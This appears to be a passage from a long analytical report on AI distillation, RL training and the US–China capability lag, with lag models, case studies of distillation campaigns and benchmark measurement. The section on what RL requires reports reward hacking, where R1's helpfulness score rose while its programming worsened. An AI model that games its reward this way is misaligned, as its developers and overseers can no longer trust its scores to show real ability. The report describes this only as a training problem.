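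*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can also make longer problems solvable by improving each step. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It solves the problem in 0.08% of attempts, and even 256 attempts give it only an 18% chance of one success. If RL on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the model solves the long problem in 36% of attempts without having learned any new kind of step.

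The clearest counterexamples come from tasks unlike those in the base model's training. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4B Qwen model failed every problem in a family of artificial puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages, it solved all of them. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model never solved two-turn mazes in 512 attempts before RL, but succeeded about 10% of the time afterward.

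Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that more training or practice in interactive tasks might change the result. Their findings are good evidence about RL on familiar mathematics and programming questions, but weak evidence of a permanent limit. Even within the limit they propose, RL could still improve models a lot, because in their experiments the RL models' pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

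### R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how much a model can learn through RL without example solutions to copy. DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model that it later used to make R1. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so 10,400 steps involved about 5.3 million attempts.

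During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000. R1-Zero learned to check and backtrack because attempts that did so were more often right, while models distilled from R1 learned to do it by copying R1's answers.

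R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at writing. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples in a readable, conversational style, then alternated RL with more fine-tuning. The first version was worse at reasoning than R1-Zero, scoring 59.0% on AIME. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, only slightly above R1-Zero, and on GPQA Diamond it scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%. R1 was much better at writing and practical programming, scoring 53.3% on a code-editing test, compared with 12.2% for R1-Zero.

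Other models had some influence on R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic text to the base model's pretraining data, but acknowledges that some of the web pages in that data contained answers from OpenAI's models. The 7B mathematics model that DeepSeek improved with RL came out before o1, so a model can learn to reason better without having seen o1's reasoning, though older ChatGPT text may still have helped.

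A more recent example is Microsoft's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* reports that the company trained it without distilling other companies' models, and that people preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its own blind tests. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes it as Microsoft's first reasoning language model that did not depend on another developer's. Human preference is a weak test of ability, and Microsoft has far more resources than most distillers, but the model is further evidence that a teacher is not essential.

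### What would a developer lose without a teacher?

The Zyphra researcher who considers cold-start data useful but not essential cites R1-Zero as evidence that Chinese developers could manage without American models. In this view, the big gains come from RL, which trains the model on its own attempts. Lambert similarly doubts, in Interconnects, that distillation is crucial to Chinese companies' post-training, and he thinks their RL systems are excellent.

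The usual argument for distilling first is that it gives RL a better start, and how much RL adds can depend on its starting point. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, RL added 4.1 points to the Gemma base model but 8.0 points to the distilled one. The three smallest Qwen models did almost as well with RL alone as with distillation and RL together. But Qwen Math 7B ended 5.4 points lower with RL than with distillation, because RL strengthened its tendency to make up outputs. A developer with a strong base model might therefore lose little in mathematics by skipping distillation, unless the model has a bad tendency that a teacher would correct. A developer with a weaker model could lose much more.

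How much computing power distillation saves also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. On a mathematics problem that takes 2,000 tokens, it has to write about 2 million tokens for each success. On a programming task that takes 200,000 tokens, it has to write about 200 million. A few thousand records of a teacher doing such long tasks could therefore save a great deal of computing power, which may be why the largest distillation campaigns sought records of tool use.

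The Zyphra researcher replies that difficulty getting the first successes rarely holds RL back. Varied tasks, accurate scoring and efficient training software are harder to get, and another company's text provides none of them. A developer cut off from American models could also learn from open-weight models or pay human experts to write solutions, though using experts would be slower and more expensive. Losing access to the best teachers would probably delay a strong developer rather than stop it, with the longest delays on new kinds of long tasks.

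### What RL requires

RL takes over from the teacher only if the student's owner can supply computing power, tasks and reliable scoring.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. That is roughly 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, not counting the base model or earlier experiments. RL also uses chips inefficiently because they spend most of the time generating text. Epoch AI assumes RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's capacity, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning.

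Further gains from RL may require far more computing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used test results for OpenAI's models to estimate that developers need 10,000 times as much RL computing to match the improvement from giving a model 100 times as much computing when it answers. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a researcher replies that there is little data and that RL has probably become more efficient since. The researcher adds that more RL can enable a model to do some tasks it could not do before, however long it thought.

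The training tasks are a separate expense. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through its training set, which implies that the set contained about 208,000 questions with checkable answers. To train agents, a developer needs working environments, such as a copy of a company's sales software in which the model can look up a customer and file a report. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build such environments. The interviewees found it hard to produce more environments without lowering their quality.

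A major worry in those interviews was reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. DeepSeek ran into this when it used a second model to score R1's answers for helpfulness. The scores went up while R1's programming got worse, so DeepSeek used that kind of reward only in the last 400 steps of training. For reasoning tasks, it relied on fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running code against tests. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering, though, because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on a standard test of such work, only 7 points more than the ordinary chat model built on the same base.

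## Can a developer that catches up by distillation go on to take the lead?

Reinforcement learning can take a student past the model it learned from, but by then the teacher's developer has usually built a better model. The lag claim is that this always happens, so a company that relies on distillation never takes the lead. Simple arithmetic shows what this claim depends on.

### A model of the lag

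Suppose the leader's best model improves by *g* points a year on some index of ability, and a student as good as any given teacher appears τ years after that teacher. At time *t*, the leader is at *g* × *t*. The student is where the leader was τ years earlier, at *g* × (*t* − τ). The gap between them is:

gap = *g* × *t* − *g* × (*t* − τ) = *g* × τ

If the leader gains 24 points a year and copying takes four months, the student trails by 24 × 4/12 = 8 points. The gap stays at 8 points while these rates hold, because each month the leader gains 2 points and the student gains the 2 points that the leader gained four months earlier. Copying in two months would cut the gap to 4 points, but even instant copying would only bring the student level with the leader.

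The numbers in this paragraph are invented, though they are not far from real ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) fitted trend lines to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In July 2026 Anthropic's line was rising by 25 points a year, Z.ai's by 16.2, OpenAI's by 14.3 and Moonshot's by 13.8. Leaving out just one model, Claude Mythos Preview, lowers Anthropic's figure to 18.1, so the trends are rough. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

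The Chinese companies' growth rates reflect both what they copied and what they discovered, and outsiders can't separate the two. This makes the lag claim hard to test, because it depends on how much of a follower's growth comes from its own discoveries.

### Adding the follower's own research

Suppose the follower's own research adds *h* = 4 points a year, a sixth of the leader's rate. Whether this is enough to take the lead depends on whether the leader makes the same discoveries.

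In the follower's best case, its discoveries are all new, the leader never adopts them, and their gains add in full to the gains from copying. The follower's level is then *g* × (*t* − τ) + *h* × *t*, and the gap is *g* × τ − *h* × *t*. The gap shrinks by 4 points a year and closes after two years.

In the worst case, the follower discovers only what the leader has also just discovered. It then gets each advance up to four months earlier than it would have from purchased text. The gap between them is (*g* − *h*) × τ, or 6.7 points, and it never closes unless the follower's research is faster than the leader's.

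The leader can also copy the follower. If it adopts each of the follower's discoveries after σ years, the gap settles at *g* × τ − *h* × σ. With a delay of six months, the gap is 8 − 2 = 6 points. To close it, the follower would have to keep each discovery to itself for two years, which is very hard for a company that publishes its weights and methods.

| Follower's own discoveries | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
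|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Same as the leader's | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| New, but the leader adopts them after six months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New, and the leader never adopts them | 4 | 0 | Follower leads by 4 |

Even the last row overstates how well the follower would do once it is ahead. The old leader's text can still teach it some skills it lacks, but fewer than before. One very good idea could put a distiller in front, but to stay there it would have to do research about as fast as the old leader.

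### Three routes for a company with fewer chips

A company can raise *h* by inventing, and it can shorten τ by distilling or by working out for itself how a rival's methods work. Epoch AI considers these three routes for a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power. It asks whether each route helps that company more than the leader, because an improvement that makes both twice as efficient leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

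**Inventing** is the only route that can produce something the leader doesn't already have. Scarcity may help. A company short of chips has to look for savings, and it can try a risky design because a failed training run costs it far less than it would cost OpenAI. DeepSeek invented a widely used way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts, as well as the RL method that scores attempts in groups.

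Epoch AI nevertheless expects the richer companies to invent faster. Testing whether an idea works at large scale takes a lot of computing power, and some ideas, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more computing power the larger the model is. The richer companies also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

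**Replicating** means rebuilding a rival's method from published hints, gossip or newly hired staff. Just knowing that something is possible helps a lot. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months the team had built a system that scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and had probably used less computing power. Several companies also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

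But the leaders can also copy the followers. They read DeepSeek's papers too, and they hire from poorer companies and universities. Epoch AI had heard that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 in about two weeks, which, if true, is much faster than any of the followers did. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

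Epoch AI thinks distillation helps a poorer company catch up more than any other route does, but that the advantage it gives is several-fold, less than tenfold. It therefore concludes that such a company probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, though it doesn't rule this out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

Distillation can still make it easier for a follower to take the lead with an invention. Suppose a follower that doesn't distill trails the leader by 20 points, while one that does trails by 8. If each has an idea worth 10 points, the first is still 10 points behind, but the distiller leads by 2. It would probably lose the lead when the former leader adopted the idea, although it could win customers and attract researchers in the meantime.

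### Freed resources or dependence?

Distillation could also let a company do more original research. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and needs 80 to get near the frontier by itself, which leaves 20 for original work. If distillation cuts the computing power needed to catch up by a factor of four, the company needs only 20 units and has 80 left. Wildeford and Bearman similarly argue that distillation gives a follower a better starting point for its next generation of models.

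However, the company doesn't have to put the 60 units it saved into research. It could use them to serve more customers or copy more skills. This is the worry behind Xu's remark about companies addicted to distillation and the warning from Huang and colleagues that quick results would draw money and young researchers away from basic work. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer copying, because original research often fails, whereas a company that copies a skill knows in advance that the skill can be learned and that customers want it.

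There is little evidence on this. DeepSeek published its best-known inventions in 2024, long before Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude. They show that a company with few chips can do original research, but not that it keeps doing so after it starts to distill heavily. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts credit efficiency as well as distillation for Chinese companies' progress, which fits the view that these companies have kept up their own research. Settling the question would require comparing the original research of similar companies that distilled to different degrees, and no one has published such a comparison.

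People also disagree about what happens when a follower loses access to its teacher models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. A cutoff might instead force followers to innovate. 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, says in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that American companies are pushing pursuers to rely on their own models, data and original training methods, though he regards this mainly as a new difficulty for the pursuers.

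In the model, a cutoff removes the copied part of the follower's progress and leaves only its own. If a follower working alone could gain 12 points a year, its gap would grow from 8 points to 20 in a year. If the need to work alone made its researchers 50% more productive, they would gain 18 points, and the gap would still grow to 14. For the cutoff to backfire, the follower's own research would have to produce more than 24 points a year, enough to replace everything it used to copy. That could happen over several years, especially if the follower also gets more chips, but a cutoff would almost certainly slow it at first.

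### What if the leaders slowed down?

In the autumn of 2026, several leading figures in the industry called for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately developing AI more slowly than companies could. One objection is that China would catch up. Replies often start from China's measured lag. *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), for example, argues that the United States is far enough ahead to keep its lead after a slowdown of about a month, so American companies could begin without an international agreement.

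tilmanr and Schaeffer object to using the lag this way, because the gap after a slowdown would depend on where Chinese capabilities come from. They count computing power, talent and data inside China as homegrown. The American-derived part consists of smuggled chips, distillation, purchased RL environments, espionage and returning researchers, and help from American models in doing research.

The table applies the lag model to three followers. Each starts 8 points and four months behind the leader, which then stops improving for a year but keeps selling its existing models.

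| Follower | Progress per year before the pause | Time to draw level | Position after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only copies | 24 copied | 4 months | Level |
| Copies and does some research | 24 copied, 4 its own | 3.4 months | 4 points ahead |
| Does not copy | 24 its own | 4 months | 16 points ahead |

The developer that distills catches up as fast as the independent one, so before the pause, nobody could tell them apart by how many months they were behind. The distilling developer then stops advancing because it has nothing new to learn from its teacher model.

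If the leader pauses for only one month, both the copier and the independent developer close the gap from 8 points to 6. The independent developer keeps that gain, but the copier's gap returns to 8 points when it reaches the month in which the leader made no progress and stands still for a month itself. Abu Baker's one-month slowdown would therefore not reduce the leader's long-run lead over a pure copier.

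Real followers combine distillation with independent development. Even the independent developer in the table learns which directions work by seeing what the leader has achieved, so it might slow down too if nobody were ahead of it.

A pause that also ended distillation would leave the pure copier 8 points behind until the pause ended. This helps explain why tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the American-derived sources. They think it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is easier to fix than the others.

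Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a lead is worth little if China can take most of it overnight by distilling American models or stealing their weights or methods. He thinks the United States can slow down anyway, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speedup is smaller than the computing advantage because researchers can't always finish a project faster by running more experiments at once.

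His estimate is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the computing power doubles the speed of research. The rule gives a rough estimate of what a slowdown would do. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power from research on more capable models to serving customers and to safety work. They estimate that capping this research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. The company in their example uses 64% of its computing power for this research. Under the square-root rule, cutting that to 15% would multiply its research speed by the square root of 15/64, or about 0.48.

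In the lag model, this reduces the leader's progress from 24 points a year to about 12. The pure copier is still four months behind, but its gap narrows to 4 points. A follower that gained 24 points a year by itself would catch up with the leader in eight months.

The cap would also eliminate the American computing advantage that Parrack describes. If both companies had used 64% of their computing power for this research, and only the American one cut back to the cap, its research computing would fall from 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's to 0.8 times. Parrack has in mind a milder policy, in which the American company matches or exceeds its rival's research computing and uses the rest of its computing power for safety and security.

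### Models that the leaders keep to themselves

So far we have assumed that the leader sells its best model as soon as it is ready. A distiller can't buy text from a model that isn't on sale, so any delay before release adds to τ. For instance, according to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its restricted release. That delay alone would add almost 3 points to the gap.

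Suppose leaders used each new model internally for six months before selling it. A student would appear ten months after its teacher was finished, and the true gap would be 24 × 10/12 = 20 points. Customers comparing products would still see a gap of 8. If the follower's own research added 10 points, its model would be 2 points better than anything on sale but still 10 points worse than the leader's best.

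In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that something like this explained why Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because they were unsure how the law would treat systems that were strong at hacking or weapons research. But a company that holds back its best model loses sales and risks a competitor releasing a similar one first. Long delays are therefore most likely when regulation or danger gives all the leaders a reason to wait, or when a company gains more from using a model for its own research than from selling access to it.

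### When AI speeds up AI research

A model that helps write training code, run experiments and find bugs could raise *g* for the company that owns it. Each better model would then help the company build the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI said in April 2026 that the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected this to change within a few years, and warned that the gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in computing power did not, because the leaders can run more copies of better models.

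METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks.

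Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

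Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The next table applies these estimates to a follower that still copies everything four months later.

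| Speed-up | Leader's progress per year | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 points | 8 points |
| 1.1 times (lowest estimate) | 26 points | 9 points |
| 1.4 times (all developers included) | 34 points | 11 points |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 46 points | 15 points |
| 2.9 times (highest estimate) | 70 points | 23 points |

In every row the follower is still four months behind. When the leader's research speeds up, it makes more progress in those four months, but the distiller doesn't fall further behind in time unless something also lengthens τ. If AI helps the follower's engineers collect data and train models more quickly, τ could even shrink. The danger for the follower is faster research by the leader combined with restricted access, which is what 祁 expects. In his view, American progress used to help Chinese companies by giving them better teacher models. Now the leaders are blocking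 distillation from their models while using those models to speed up their own research, so a fairly steady lag could turn into a lasting difference in research speed. He says there isn't yet enough evidence that this has happened.

### How strong is the evidence of a speed-up?

Other evidence points the same way as METR's main estimate. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities. In a public report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, and that METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review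 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was more cautious. In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, an interview from September, before METR's assessment appeared, he said that what OpenAI and Anthropic had published was not very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was about to begin. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's programming agent, had been doubling every month. Even that might partly reflect people moving to Codex from ChatGPT, because the figures may have left out ChatGPT use.

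METR's work answers some of this, because it measured how fast the models improved as well as how much researchers used them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders are left with the index, which mostly covers tasks with clear answers. METR also studied only one company.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the one-time jump much harder to believe. A rival that tracks only released models would therefore tend to underestimate both how far ahead the leader is and how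 fast it is improving.

AI probably now speeds up Anthropic's research substantially. It is less clear that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its followers at the same rate, since they also use AI in their research.

### Teacher or research assistant?

A follower can distill a rival's model, or it can use the model as any customer might, to write software, plan experiments and look for errors. tilmanr and Schaeffer list these uses separately, though they are easy to confuse. In the lag model, distillation lets the follower copy what the leader has, whereas using the model as a research assistant raises *h*, the only term that can put the follower in front.

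Suppose the follower's discoveries are all new and the leader never adopts them. With the original numbers, the follower needs *g* × τ / *h* = 8/4 = 2 years to draw level. If AI makes both companies' research 1.5 times as fast, the gap becomes 12 points and the follower's own research adds 6 a year, so drawing level still takes two years. But Epoch AI's point about asymmetry applies here too. If AI makes the leader's research 1.9 times as fast and the follower's only 1.3 times, the gap is 15.2 points, the follower adds 5.2 a year, and drawing level takes 2.9 years.

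The follower is likely to get less help from AI assistants than the leaders do, because it can buy only the models they sell, while they use unreleased models and can run far more copies. It also needs chips to run the experiments an assistant proposes. And if the leader cuts off access, the follower loses the assistant the same day, whereas a student model keeps what it learned from its teacher.

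Distillation can partly fix that last problem. A company that trains its model on records of another model's programming work gets its own programming assistant. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was already level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Faster code of this kind reduces the chip time every experiment needs. A distiller with such a model can continue its research without the teacher, though with a weaker assistant than the leaders have.

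You can't tell from the number of exchanges which use a customer has in mind. If 100 engineers each made 200 requests a day to a programming agent, they would produce 5 million exchanges in 250 working days, about as many as a large distillation campaign. The content is better evidence, since an engineer wants a particular bug fixed, while a distiller wants many varied examples with the reasoning written out. But a company could save its engineers' sessions and train on them later, so the same exchanges could serve both purposes.

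## What does the record of Chinese models show?

The record of Chinese developers is the best real-world test of the lag claim. American officials accuse several of these developers of distilling American models since late 2024, and outside testers have compared the two countries' models since before then. The comparisons show fairly well how far behind Chinese models have been, but they are much less useful for estimating how far behind those models would have been without distillation.

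### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June 10 letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that ran from April 22 to June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory that named these four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.ai. The table lists Anthropic's counts beside the agencies' accusations, as reported in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

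| Company | Claude exchanges reported by Anthropic | The agencies' accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Extracted hidden reasoning and data for RL |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Distilled 18 American models, starting in mid-2025 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Ran campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024 |
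| StepFun | – | Took reasoning and programming skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | – | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Anthropic traced the accounts mainly through technical records. It linked some requests to senior Moonshot staff and others to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such a fast switch suggests that MiniMax thought the quality of the teacher mattered, but Anthropic did not estimate how much MiniMax's model improved.

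The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) points out that these counts are minimums, come from Anthropic itself and cover different periods. The counts also leave out every teacher except Claude. Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek is tiny, but the agencies say DeepSeek also used models from three other companies, for which they give no comparable count.

The agencies made a stronger claim than Anthropic did, calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They thought China's government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

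They also objected that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it obtained by distillation. Adding the price of that text would probably not change the figure much. Fortune (2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5 as $50 per million output tokens, and even at that high price, ten billion tokens would cost $500,000. The larger omission is the money American companies spent developing the teacher models.

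A list of teachers also doesn't show what each student learned from them. CyberScoop lists Grok 4 among the teachers for R1 and one other DeepSeek model, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, almost six months after R1.

### What the Chinese side says

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and defended the practice as widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the ministry called the advisory groundless and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who credited China's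 progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

The ministry is right that American companies also train on the output of Chinese models. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

Chinese researchers' publications are good evidence that the practice is common. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating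 several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to train a small model to do the coordinating.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because companies could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but they do not tell companies to distill American models.

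Most of this work is far from the frontier, since the student models in these papers were small and GPT-4o was an old teacher model by 2026. The review shows that distillation is a normal part of AI development in China, as it is elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models.

Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that users noticed Kimi K2.5 sometimes calling itself Claude. The blogger gleech cites an analysis that found a 2025 Kimi model closer in writing style to Claude than to its own base model. Moonshot probably trained on some of Claude's text, although a model could also pick up the name from web pages. Neither observation is much evidence about ability, because style is the easiest thing to copy.

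### Could Moonshot have distilled Fable 5 in 15 days?

The most specific dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. On July 22, 2026, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote that since Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

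Xian left out part of the history. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on June 9, according to scaling01. On June 12 the Commerce Department restricted it and Anthropic disabled it worldwide. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls. It began restoring access the next day. Moonshot therefore could have bought text from Fable 5 on about 18 days before K3's launch, three in June and 15 in July.

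Nobody could pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in that time, so K3's base model can't have been trained on Fable 5's output. But fine-tuning on purchased text takes days, so Moonshot could have added some of that output at the end of training. Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't address the accusation that Moonshot also used other American models, many of which had been on sale for months.

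### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI has the longest series of measurements. On its Capabilities Index (ECI), every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In figures that run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The ECI is built on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model one number for its ability, *c*, and each test two numbers. The difficulty *d* is the ability at which a model would score 50%, and the slope *s* measures how quickly scores rise as ability increases. The usual formula is:

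expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*c* − *d*)))

If a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, one with 155 scores 73%, and one with 160 scores 88%. Epoch AI chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published results. A model doesn't need a score on every test, and a good score on a hard test counts for more than one on an easy test.

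The lag can then be calculated from release dates. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. Google had passed that score with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, so K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind. But K2.6's score has an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, the first American model to match it would be GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, while at the high end K2.6 would have beaten every model on sale that day. The American models' scores tend to be wrong in the same direction as K2.6's, so the lag is less uncertain than these extremes suggest, but a one-month difference between two estimates of the lag doesn't mean much.

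Raschka used a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and counted only models with published weights. For each model, he measured the time from the first day a closed model on public sale had reached the same score to the day the weights became public. The table lists his results beside those of Epoch AI and scaling01.

| Source and index | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
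|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI, 2023–2025 | All Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, ECI, from January 2026 | Open-weight models from any country | 4 months on average |
| scaling01, ECI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, at announcement | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, July 2026 | Kimi K3, at announcement | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | DeepSeek-R1, at release of weights | 130 days |
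| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3, at release of weights | 95 days |
| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release of weights on November 4 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3 | 93 days |

### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Epoch AI's seven-month average lag covers three years and includes closed Chinese models, while its four-month figure covers only open-weight models in early 2026. The two figures therefore do not show that China's lag fell from seven months to four, even though the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese.

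The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 only because 29 days had passed. A backward-looking lag grows by one day each day and drops when the follower releases something better. Measuring on the day of a Chinese launch therefore gives a shorter lag than measuring just before the next one.

The largest differences between estimates come from the choice of tests. The two estimates for Kimi K3 in July used the same method but came out more than three months apart. K3 was strong at short programming problems and agent tasks, which made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. scaling01 also notes that Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 tests, none of which covered cybersecurity or demanding mathematics.

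Strong models get nearly the same scores on easy tests, so including those tests in an index shrinks the gap between the models. In the example above, models with abilities of 155 and 160 scored 73% and 88% on a test of difficulty 150. On a test of difficulty 130 with the same slope, they would score 99.3% and 99.8%. An index that averaged the two tests would put the models about 8 points apart, compared with 15 points on the harder test alone.

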